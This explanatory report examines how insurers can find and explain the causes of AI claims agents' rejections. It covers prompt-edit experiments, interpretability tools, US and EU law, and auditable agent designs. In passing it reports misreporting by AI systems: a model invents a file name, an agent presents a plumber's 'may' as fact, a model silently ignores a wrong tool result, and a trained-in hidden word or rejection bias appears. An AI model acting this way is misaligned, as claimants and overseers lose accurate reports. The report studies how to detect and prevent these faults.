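|---|---|---|
| "began" | 27 of 30 rejected | 26 of 30 rejected |
| "may have begun" | 26 of 30 rejected | 3 of 30 rejected |

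Changing either fact alone in the actual case (top left) makes almost no difference. The engineer can see that the facts mattered only by changing both. With ten facts, she would have ten single changes to test but 45 pairs, so she needs some idea of where to look. The less demanding methods can help with this, though they are too unreliable to settle the question.

### Automated experiments on unexpected behavior

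Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of experiment. Their program runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, and a second model looks for surprising behavior in the responses. The second model then proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them and measures how often the behavior still occurs. A typical investigation involves 5 to 15 edits and costs $1 to $2.

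In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The code named the two inputs "max" and "min". With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 responses. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

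Some causes would be hard to guess from the output. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An insurer might give its agent a similar instruction to get a neatly completed form. If the form asked when the leak began, the agent might make up a date instead of reporting that nobody knew.

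These experiments start from behavior that occurred without a planted cause, unlike tests with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because the second model's written explanations may be partly wrong or leave out important causes. In their evaluation, they counted an edit as changing the behavior if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They left out edits with effects in between, which an insurer answering an appeal could not do.

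The wording of an edit can also affect the result. When another model carried out the same edits from a description, about 10% of the results did not replicate. The engineer in the leak case should therefore try several phrasings, such as "possibly began" and "may have begun". The program studied responses to single prompts, more than 90% of which came from ordinary chatbot conversations. By contrast, an agent's run has many steps, and a change at one of them can affect all the later ones.

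### Predicting the result without the experiment

An investigator who could predict what a change would do could skip the re-runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether looking inside the model helps make such predictions. For each token of text it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability tools are meant to turn these numbers into something a person can read.

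The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would substantially change the behavior. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools on the model that produced the transcript. An activation oracle answers questions about the model's activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labeled features.

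| What Opus 4.8 could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

The score is the probability that Opus rated an edit that changed the behavior higher than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The table covers 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma 3 27B. None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The same was true for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions for Gemma. With the natural-language autoencoder, Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

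The tools usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but almost never a link between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly connected the two in only three. For the leak claim, the engineer would similarly learn that the model represented both a long leak and a rejection, which the engineer already knew from the log.

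Training a model to predict its own reactions worked better. After training on the results of earlier experiments, two models came close to Opus 4.8 at predicting which edits would change their behavior. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so the researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behavior. Mayne and colleagues, using a different test, did find a small advantage for models' own explanations.

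### What model internals can still show

The result applies to three tools that read activations without changing them. Other methods, or better versions of these tools, might do more. The test also covered only behavior that an edit to the prompt could explain. Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability matters most where no such edit exists, for example when investigators want to know whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write it down.

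The same kinds of tools have helped find behavior that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Such behavior often shows up as something that doesn't belong in the context. One model, for instance, had a secret word, and investigators could find it by looking for active concepts that appeared nowhere in the prompt. If a vendor had trained a claims agent to favor rejection in certain cases, a similar search might reveal it. In the leak case, however, everything that led to the rejection was in the text, so such a search would find no foreign concept.

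A model's internals can also suggest an explanation that its text doesn't give. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) in which a model received a wrong result from a calculator and reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The natural-language autoencoder indicated that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. It would be a serious matter for an insurer if a claims agent silently ignored a result from the policy database, even if the agent's decision was correct.

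But Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described this behavior to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked each model ten times for five possible explanations. Both models listed the right explanation first every time. For the other three cases from the same work, the right explanation was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts. Coming up with explanations may therefore be the easier part, and the engineer still has to find out which one is true.

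Someone who can run the model on her own computers could change its activations and see whether the decision changes. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this method from their test because it comes close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. An insurer has no reason to exclude it, but most insurers rent models whose activations they cannot access. They can still change "began" back to "may have begun" and count the rejections, a test that is also easier to explain to the householder.

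## What the law requires insurers to explain

What the householder can find out about her rejection depends on where she lives and which law she uses. Rules on rejection letters mostly require the insurer to state a ground for the rejection. A lawsuit for bad faith or discrimination, or a request under European data protection law, can depend on what actually caused it.

### What a rejection letter must contain

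American states regulate insurance, and most have an unfair-claims-practices law modeled on one that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners drafted. The model law calls for a prompt, reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis for rejecting a claim. California's version, in section 790.03 of its Insurance Code, requires the insurer to explain which part of the policy it relied on and how that part relates to the facts or the law. The state's claims regulations also require the rejection letter to give the factual and legal basis for each reason.

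Suppose the letter in the leak case states that the policy excludes leaks lasting 14 days or more, and that this leak began weeks before the claim. A regulator who read only the letter would probably find nothing wrong with it, because it names a policy term and applies it to this leak. But the plumber's report would show the regulator that the letter presents a guess as a fact. Because nobody phoned the plumber, the insurer may also have broken another common rule in these laws, which forbids refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation.

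Even a careful comparison with the report would not show whether the agent would have rejected the claim anyway because of its fraud score. California's wording, which refers to what the insurer "relied on", seems to require the actual cause. If the fraud score decided the claim, a letter citing only the exclusion would be false, even if the exclusion fitted the facts. But these laws mostly target insurers that break the rules knowingly or as a general practice, so a single false letter may have no consequences.

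### Health and disability plans from employers

Many Americans get health or disability insurance through employer plans governed by a 1974 federal law called ERISA. A plan that denies a claim must give "specific reasons" in language the claimant can understand, as the Department of Labor noted in *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (2000). The detailed rules are in *Claims procedure*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations.

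ERISA does not apply to home insurance, so this example uses an invented disability claim with the same mistake. The plan excludes conditions that began before coverage did. The claimant's doctor writes that her back condition "may" have begun earlier, but the agent writes in its summary that it did. The table compares what the denial notice must contain with what this agent could supply.

| Required in the notice | What the agent could write |
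|---|---|
| The specific reason | The condition began before the cover did |
| The plan term behind the decision | The exclusion for earlier conditions |
| Any further material needed to complete the claim, and why | Nothing, because the agent treats the date as settled |
| Why the plan did not follow the view of the claimant's own doctor | Nothing, because the agent's summary agrees with its conclusion |
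| The internal rules relied on, or a statement that none exist | Any guideline that the agent cites |

The third and fourth items would be the most useful to the claimant because they would point her to the doubtful date. The agent leaves them out because of the error they could have exposed. The last item concerns causes, because it covers a rule only if the plan relied on it. An instruction to the agent to use the earliest date mentioned in a medical report would presumably count as an internal rule, but the agent might not cite it, and the operator might not think of it as a rule.

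The claimant can also ask for the records relevant to her claim, free of charge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these include anything "generated in the course of" the decision, whether or not the plan relied on it. This should cover the agent's summary of the doctor's report, if the plan stored it, and the claimant could then check the summary against the report. The rule predates language models and does not mention a chain of thought that the plan holds only in encrypted form.

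Plans must also have safeguards to check that they follow their own terms and, where appropriate, treat similar claimants consistently. An agent that rejects the same claim in 60% of runs and escalates it in the rest would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, even if every letter it wrote cited a valid exclusion. On appeal, a health or disability plan must have someone else decide without deferring to the first decision. Before upholding a disability denial for a new reason, the plan must give the claimant that reason early enough for her to respond.

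### When the cause decides a lawsuit

Courts may treat a change of reasons as evidence against the insurer. In 2011, an appeals court ruled against a disability plan at Honda, finding that the plan's reasons were "shifting and inconsistent as well as illogical". The Department of Labor quotes that decision in a rule on disability claims. An insurer that asks its agent for a fresh explanation at each stage of an appeal could give inconsistent reasons by accident, because the agent may answer differently each time.

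In a bad-faith lawsuit, a policyholder argues that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing her claim and knew this or did not care. The test varies by state, but courts generally look at what the insurer knew when it decided. In the variant where an inspector later finds six weeks of rot, the insurer can use the rot to defend its refusal to pay, but it cannot claim that the rot was why it refused. The householder might still lose, because in many states she can win a bad-faith case over a refusal only if the policy covered the loss.

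Discrimination cases can depend on a cause that can't be seen in any single file. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois alleged that the insurer's automated screening subjected them to more paperwork and longer delays than white homeowners. A federal judge let part of the case continue in 2023. The plaintiffs objected to how the insurer selected claims for closer scrutiny, which is similar to the question of why an agent escalates a case. Even if each homeowner's file contained a good reason to request another document, the screening could still have treated the groups differently.

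### What UnitedHealth has to disclose about nH Predict

The best-known American lawsuit over AI and insurance claims is also about what caused the insurer's decisions. Patients with private Medicare plans and patients' families accuse UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off coverage for care after a hospital stay. The program only predicts how long the care will last, so it is not an agent.

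Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but a judge let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The company could therefore lose even where a denial was medically justified, if the plaintiffs show that the nH Predict software made the decision. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage, and the court has not yet ruled on this.

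UnitedHealth wanted to begin with evidence about the named patients only, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) then set out what the company must hand over. Much of the order covers material going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | It may withhold |
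|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, its goals, its expected benefits and whether its purpose was to replace doctors' decisions | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on the tool, and the board's members | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff | Performance, pay and discipline records for those who recommend care after a hospital stay | Disciplinary records of all other employees |
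| Money | Expected savings on this kind of care, and related documents on buying naviHealth, the tool's developer | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |

The disclosed documents could show whether managers expected staff to follow the tool. Without the tool's data and rules, the plaintiffs will have trouble finding out why it would predict, say, 17 days for one patient and 25 for another. They may not need to know, because their case is about who decided rather than how the tool reached its estimate.

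The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is relevant, but it does not show how much was due to the software and how much to new managers or targets.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent other patients. The exchange of factual evidence runs until March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

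The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that the principles behind the March order apply to other kinds of insurance. A homeowner suing over an AI agent's rejection of a claim could cite the order, but it is one trial court's ruling on evidence. It also relies on a promise in UnitedHealth's documents, and a home insurer may never have made a similar one.

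### Laws that require a person to decide

Some recent laws specify who must make a decision but don't require a fuller explanation of it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that judgment. The software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups.

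Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, a medical director must personally review any denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. The last requirement concerns why the director denied the claim. Her signature shows that she approved the denial, but not whether she would have denied the claim without the software's recommendation.

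Medicare is testing a similar division of work in WISeR, a six-year pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, and a clinician has to confirm any refusal. The companies earn a share of the money their reviews save Medicare, which gives them an incentive to refuse more requests. That incentive would not appear in a letter explaining that a treatment failed to meet Medicare's criteria.

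None of these three measures would help with the leak claim, because they cover only medical care. They also depend on the reviewer doing more than agreeing with the machine, and the experiments and the Cigna case described earlier give reason to doubt that reviewers will.

### What American regulators can ask an insurer

The NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023 applies to all kinds of insurance, and around half the states have adopted it. It reminds insurers that existing laws, including those on unfair claims practices, apply to decisions they make with AI. Insurers should have a written program for managing their AI systems, including those they buy from vendors, and regulators may ask for documents about how the systems work and how the insurer tests them.

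Under the bulletin, insurers should consider how well they can explain a result to the affected consumer when they decide how strict their controls should be. The bulletin does not define a good explanation or give the householder a new right to one. A regulator could use it to ask how the insurer tests its agent's summaries, which is more useful than asking whether one letter cites the right clause.

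The NAIC is now developing a common set of questions for such inquiries. Participating states began piloting them in their examinations of insurers in March 2026 (NAIC meeting summary, 2026). Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* reports that 12 states are taking part and are looking mainly at possible harm to consumers, including from a lack of transparency. The NAIC planned to revise the questions in September and October, according to *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Monitaur.

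The insurer's answers would go to the regulator, not the policyholder. They would also describe the insurer's systems in general, so they might reveal that an agent often treats doubts as facts, but not which claims it rejected as a result.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

If the householder lived in the European Union, she could use its data protection law, the GDPR. It lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22.

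A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. When she asked for an explanation, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit. It said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this account did not match the assessment that had led to the refusal.

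The Court of Justice ruled that the woman in the case had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, since neither is concise and understandable. It also cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its system is too complicated. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

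This comes closer to requiring insurers to state the cause of a decision than any of the American rules on rejection letters. A letter citing the 14-day exclusion would not be enough if the fraud score had decided the claim. Nor would a complete log of the agent's nine steps, although the insurer would need one to write an accurate explanation.

The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It did not address systems whose results vary from run to run. With such an agent, the insurer could report only a change in the rejection rate, such as the fall from 90% to 20% in the earlier example. To be honest with the claimant, the insurer might have to say that the agent would probably, but not certainly, have decided differently.

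The householder might find the error more easily by asking for her data instead of an explanation. The GDPR lets people see the personal data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected, and the Court noted that the law also covers data the company generates itself. The agent's statement that her leak began weeks ago is probably data of this kind. If the insurer had kept the summary, she could compare it with the plumber's report and ask for a correction.

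The right to an explanation of the logic applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an insurer could try to avoid it by having a handler approve each rejection. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By analogy, an agent's recommendation might count as a decision if handlers nearly always follow it. But that case involved two separate companies, and it is uncertain how far the reasoning extends to an insurer's own staff.

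### Whether the AI Act covers claims agents

The EU's AI Act would fill part of this gap for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The organization must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets an affected person ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can apply when a human makes the final decision.

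Most private claims agents will probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this as covering the choice of whom to insure, on what terms and at what price. They place health insurance claims management outside the category, because checking whether a claim is valid and deciding how much to pay is a different task. Home and motor insurance are not on the list, so the leak claim would be outside it even if the Commission changed its position on health claims.

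An agent that handles claims might also be assessing risk. For example, an agent handling a health claim might find that the policyholder left an illness off her application and recommend canceling her policy. The Commission's draft guidelines count revoking a policy or changing its terms as part of access to insurance, so this recommendation might count as risk assessment. Splitting the work among several agents might not avoid the rules, because the drafts also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. An agent that decides on essential public benefits for a government agency is high-risk under a separate heading.

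The Commission plans to adopt the draft guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that they will not be binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Insurers with high-risk systems also have more time to comply. An amending law, in force since July 27, postponed the main duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Under the draft guidelines, financial institutions need not bring older high-risk systems into line unless they significantly change the design after the relevant date.

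### Whether existing duties are enough

Insurers argue that they do not need a separate law on AI because they are already accountable for their decisions. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told regulators that the industry was united in seeing no need for a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) and wanted further guidance instead, according to NAIC minutes (2025). In Europe, the Actuarial Association of Europe's *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025) says that existing rules on insurers' finances, data protection and digital security already achieve much of the AI Act's purpose.

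There is a good case for not requiring insurers to explain an agent's reasoning. If an insurer wrongly rejects the leak claim, it owes the householder the money whether the mistake came from an agent, a fraud model or an employee. She can win by showing that the leak lasted three days, without proving what went on inside the agent. Requiring the insurer to explain the agent's reasoning might produce longer letters without getting her paid any sooner.

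The actuaries do support some new rules, and asked for explicit coverage of high-impact uses, such as automated eligibility decisions in life and health insurance and decisions based on shared fraud databases. Consumer advocates would go further. Recommendations on the consumer-law blog that published *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) call for the AI Act to cover all financial services and for providers of AI-powered services to be liable for harm from their systems' outputs.

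The main weakness in the insurers' argument is that liability depends on someone disputing the decision. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its automated denials, as described earlier. If an insurer wrongly rejects 100 householders' claims for $8,400 each, and five householders appeal and win, it pays $42,000 and keeps $798,000, before any penalties or legal costs. It may never learn that the other 95 rejections were wrong.

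A clearer account of the cause could lead more claimants to appeal. The householder may not know when her leak began, so she would struggle to dispute a letter stating that it began weeks ago. If the insurer explained that it had inferred the date from the plumber's report, she could ring the plumber to check.

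## Agents built so that each decision records its grounds

An insurer can build an agent that cannot reject a claim until it has recorded a rule and the facts that satisfy that rule. This avoids some of the work of reconstructing the reasons later. A language model reads the documents, and ordinary code checks what the model wrote before the decision takes effect.

In one insurance task from *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service agents in regulated industries, GPT-5.4-mini submitted a draft for a total-loss review. The outcome was correct, but a fixed rule applied afterward showed that the agent had never checked whether the person reporting the claim had the authority to do so. The same rule could have blocked the submission if it had run first. A language model also graded the run and found two more procedural faults that the written rules did not cover.

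### A model proposes and fixed code decides

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design called Agentic Redux. Each agent can read only the part of the records it needs for its job. It can propose changes to the records but cannot make them. Fixed code, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, can read all the records and decides whether to make each proposed change.

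Sterling built the design for Arizona Medicaid's rules on drug tests. The program covers up to three detailed tests in 90 days for a patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result, but only one every seven days after a relapse. In Sterling's example, a patient has a detailed test on March 23, and a quick test on March 26 detects opioids. His clinic orders another detailed test the same day. A billing agent without a record of the relapse would predict that the program will pay. The fixed code also receives the quick test result, so it can apply the seven-day rule.

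For each proposal *a*, the code first works out what the records *s* would look like afterward:

ŝ = apply(s, a)

It then tests ŝ against a list of written rules, in order. If ŝ passes them all, the code makes the change. If ŝ fails a rule, the code stops and either refuses the proposal or escalates it to a person, as the rule's author specified. In every case, the code adds one entry to a log. After a failure, the entry names the rule and includes a short message about what went wrong.

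### What the proofs cover

Sterling proves that if the records satisfy every rule at the start, they still do after any number of steps, whatever the agents propose. This holds because only an approved proposal changes the records, and the code approves a proposal only after testing the result. Sterling also proves that the log gains exactly one entry per decision and that earlier entries never change. Neither theorem assumes that the language model is reliable.

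For escalated cases, Sterling assumes that all other work stops until an authorized person decides, so that the person sees up-to-date records. Every human decision in the log therefore points to exactly one earlier escalation, and no escalation receives two decisions. The person may break the rules, but the log then shows which ones. In the twin leak claim, the handler would see the rule that caused the escalation instead of "needs review".

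An insurer with thousands of open claims could hardly stop work on all of them whenever one needed a handler. It could run a separate copy of the system for each claim, but the code couldn't then enforce a rule that spans several claims, such as a yearly limit on payments.

The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the system, and Sterling warns that real software has bugs. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, although Sterling checked them and corrected mistakes in earlier versions. The theorems also cover only what the system must never do, so an agent that left every claim undecided would satisfy them all.

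A false fact in the records can pass every rule, and the code enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. When the code approves a proposal, the formal definition of the log entry also includes the action and the time but leaves the reason blank. The entry for an approved proposal to reject a claim could therefore show that the code allowed the rejection without naming the exclusion. To prevent this, the insurer would have to make the ground for rejection part of the proposal and add a rule that blocks any rejection without one.

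### Decision trees with questions in plain language

The Agentic Classification Tree leaves less of the decision to the model. In *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the insurer AXA's research group and several universities, a model answers yes-or-no questions about a text. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer determines the result. The list of answers therefore shows exactly how the system reached its result, which a chain of thought may not.

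The system learns its questions from examples with known answers. It starts with a generic question and measures how well the model's replies separate the two classes. For a group in which a share *p* belongs to one class, the measure is

Gini impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A group's impurity is 0 when all its claims belong to the same class and 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. For example, suppose an insurer rejected 50 of 100 past claims. A question puts 60 claims in the "yes" group, including 48 rejections, and 40 in the "no" group, including two. The groups' impurities are 0.32 and 0.095, so the question reduces the impurity from 0.5 to a weighted average of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.095 = 0.23.

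A model then compares the examples that the question sorted correctly with those it got wrong, and rewrites the question. After up to 20 rewrites, the system keeps the version with the lowest impurity. In one medical example, the resulting question was whether the patient was coughing up blood.

The table shows average accuracy across four fairly small models. DSPy improves a prompt by adding worked examples. The word-based rules, which come from the RuleFit method, depend only on which words a text contains and use no language model.

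| Task | Step-by-step prompting | DSPy | ACT | Word-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis | 62.3% | 65.1% | 72.8% | 80.2% |
| Spam emails | 89.4% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules | 84.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| Bank customers who leave | 49.8% | 54.1% | 65.2% | 63.0% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 94.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 75.2% |

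On average, ACT was 9.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary step-by-step prompting and 4.7 points more accurate than DSPy. The first comparison gives ACT an advantage because it learned from at least 600 examples per task, while the ordinary prompt had none. These averages also use the better of two ACT settings for each task. With the cheaper setting, ACT averaged 80.9%, barely above DSPy's 80.4%. Still, the results show that making a model decide through explicit questions does not have to reduce its accuracy.

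An insurer that trained such a tree on its past claims decisions would get a description of how it made them, including its mistakes. A question might sort past claims well but have no basis in the policy. The list of answers would then show part of the cause of a rejection but not a ground for it. The insurer could avoid this by writing the questions from the policy, but it would need many of them. Even the deepest trees in the path-length tests used only about three questions per case, while a claim in *InsClaimBench* involves about 23 judgments.

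The questions must also have yes-or-no answers. In the leak claim, if one question is whether the leak lasted 14 days or more, the plumber's "may" fits neither branch.

### The leak claim rebuilt

The following version of the leak claim combines the two ideas. At step 3, the model fills in a field called "leak lasted 14 days or more" with yes, no or unknown, and copies the words from the plumber's report that support its choice. This replaces the free-form summary it wrote before. Fixed code checks that the quotation appears in the report. The agent can propose a rejection, but only the code can send it to the claims system.

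The earlier formula for the exclusion now needs a third value. Let yes be 1, no be 0 and unknown be ½. Then

exclusion = min(e, k, v, 1 − z)

As before, e stands for the long leak, k for its connection to the damage, v for the validity of the clause and z for an exception that restores cover. The code lets the agent use the exclusion only if the result is 1. In the leak case, e is ½ and nothing else is in doubt, so the result is ½ and the code blocks the rejection. It logs that the length of the leak is unknown and sends the claim, with the plumber's sentence attached, to a handler. If an exception clearly applied, the result would be 0, and the insurer could pay without finding out how long the pipe leaked.

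The closest published system, described in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026), checks medical bills. It uses code to check dates, quantities and combinations of billing codes. For each item, a model decides whether the doctor's notes support it, contradict it or lack necessary information. For either of the first two answers, the model must quote the notes exactly. If the code can't find the quotation in the notes, it marks the item as impossible to assess.

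Their system withholds approval when information is missing. A claims agent that copied this rule exactly would refuse to pay whenever a plumber was unsure, so in the rebuilt claim "unknown" blocks rejection as well as approval. The insurer also has to decide what happens if the plumber still can't say when the leak began.

### Which errors the quotation catches

Suppose the plumber's sentence was "The leak may have begun weeks ago." The model could fill in the form in several ways.

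| Value | Quotation | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | "The leak may have begun weeks ago" | Refuses the rejection and escalates the claim |
| Yes | "The leak began weeks ago" | Cannot find the words, so it changes the value to unknown |
| Yes | "begun weeks ago" | Finds the words and allows the rejection |
| Yes | "The leak may have begun weeks ago" | Finds the words and allows the rejection |

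The second row shows the original mistake, which the new design catches at step 3, before compaction removes the report. The third row passes because the model cut the quotation short, but the insurer can prevent this by requiring the model to quote whole sentences.

In the last row, the quotation is accurate but the model has misread it. Comparing text can't catch this error, and Hölter and colleagues acknowledge that their check tests only whether the words are present. Even a single matching letter can pass. But a person can now spot the mistake much more easily, because the word "may" appears next to the value "yes". The householder could spot it too if the rejection letter included both.

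Other systems have the same weakness. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a prototype for deciding whether to insure businesses. Some of its ten rules send an application to a human no matter how confident the system is. But these rules depend on details that the system has extracted from the application, such as a driver's traffic violations. If the system misses a violation, the rule will not send the application to a human.

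Fixed code also cannot make up for doubtful inputs. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) had a model list the factors in a logistics problem and score how they affect each other, then used code to classify each factor's role. Over 100 runs, the model's factors matched an average of 55.5% of the 26 in an earlier human study. For the factors that matched, the roles agreed 57% of the time. The human study was not necessarily right. Anyone could repeat the code's calculations exactly, but doing so would not show which list of factors to trust.

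### Reasons that the form does not record

The model may also choose a value for a reason it does not give. In the leak claim, a high fraud score might make it more likely to write "yes" and then find a sentence to quote. The form would look the same if the model had based its answer on the report alone.

The insurer can rule out this cause by not showing the fraud score to the model that fills in the field. Hölter and colleagues give their model only the notes, the billed item and the rule that applies to it. Sterling proves more generally that an agent's proposal cannot depend directly on any record it does not see. This is an advantage over the original agent, where an engineer needed hundreds of runs to measure a small effect of the fraud score.

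Anything the model is given can still influence its decision, including the householder's address at the top of the plumber's report. The insurer could remove the address, but removing too much would also do harm. For example, the model would need a water bill that showed normal use until five days before the claim, because it would help to date the leak.

The log of refused proposals can also help show why the agent rejected the claim. Suppose the agent tries to reject it under the 14-day exclusion and the code refuses. The agent then proposes a rejection for late reporting, and the code accepts it. A letter would mention only late reporting, but Sterling's design logs each attempt, so an auditor could see that the agent had tried the 14-day exclusion first.

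### Accuracy with and without the checks

Hölter and colleagues compared their system with a single request in which the model received all the rules and made the whole decision. They used 36 invented cases and four models that they ran on their own computers. A false approval is a bill that the system approved but should not have.

| Model | Correct with checks | Correct with a single request | False approvals with checks | False approvals with a single request |
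|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

In total, the system with checks was right in 111 of 144 decisions (77%), compared with 118 (82%) for the single request. It made six false approvals, compared with 16 for the single request, but nearly all of that difference came from MedGemma. Small differences between the figures mean little because each model ran only once, and because Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases and expected answers, which two of the researchers then edited.

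Some of the lost accuracy came from the quotation check. In one case, the bill included an examination that, according to the notes, the doctor had not carried out. Gemma found the contradiction but supplied no quotation, so the system reported that it could not assess the bill. Across two versions of the system, the check overrode 21 of 632 possible judgments, and 19 of the 21 had been correct.

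That is an error rate of about 3% per judgment. With 23 judgments and independent errors, about half of all claims would contain at least one wrongly overridden judgment, since 1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50. If sending each of these claims to a handler cost $30, the average cost across all claims would be $15. The real figure would probably be lower, because an override does not always affect the outcome and stronger models may copy quotations more reliably.

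The checks did keep decisions consistent with the judgments behind them. One bill contained a code that was not in the catalog. In the single request, Qwen3 14B wrote that no rule applied to the item but approved the bill anyway. The system with checks could not do this, because its code calculates the decision from the individual judgments.

Telling the models what evidence to look for also helped. For 14 billed items, the notes lacked something the rules required. Four models recognized the gap in 44 of 56 attempts when given a list of those requirements, compared with 29 without it. In the leak claim, the field should therefore specify what would count as evidence, such as a start date given as fact in the report.

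### Writing the rules and handling unusual claims

Someone has to write the rules before this approach can work. For *InsClaimBench*, claims experts and language models extracted the rules from policy terms, laws and expert knowledge, then sorted them into general rules, rules for one type of insurance and rules for one product. In Sterling, an expert writes an ontology, a structured description of the things in a field and how they relate, and a language model derives the rules from it. The expert can then follow a typical case from start to finish and look for steps that should be impossible but no rule forbids.

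The rules also need maintenance. The billing system uses the catalog edition that was valid on the date of treatment, and does not assess the bill if it finds none or more than one. A claims agent could choose the policy wording in the same way, which would prevent it from applying this year's terms to a leak that happened last year. The test catalog had only 14 codes, and its two editions differed in a single limit. Hölter and colleagues did not test how much work a real catalog would take.

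A mistake in a rule affects every claim the rule covers. If someone typed 10 days instead of 14, the code would let the agent reject every valid claim for a leak of 10 to 13 days. But the log would show the same rule each time, so the insurer could find all the affected claims once it noticed the mistake.

Unusual claims are harder. Suppose a pipe leaked for eight days, a repair held for a month, and the pipe then leaked for eight more days. The form does not specify whether this counts as a leak of 14 days or more. A model that notices the problem can enter "unknown" and leave the decision to a handler, but one that adds the two periods can enter "yes" with accurate quotations for both periods.

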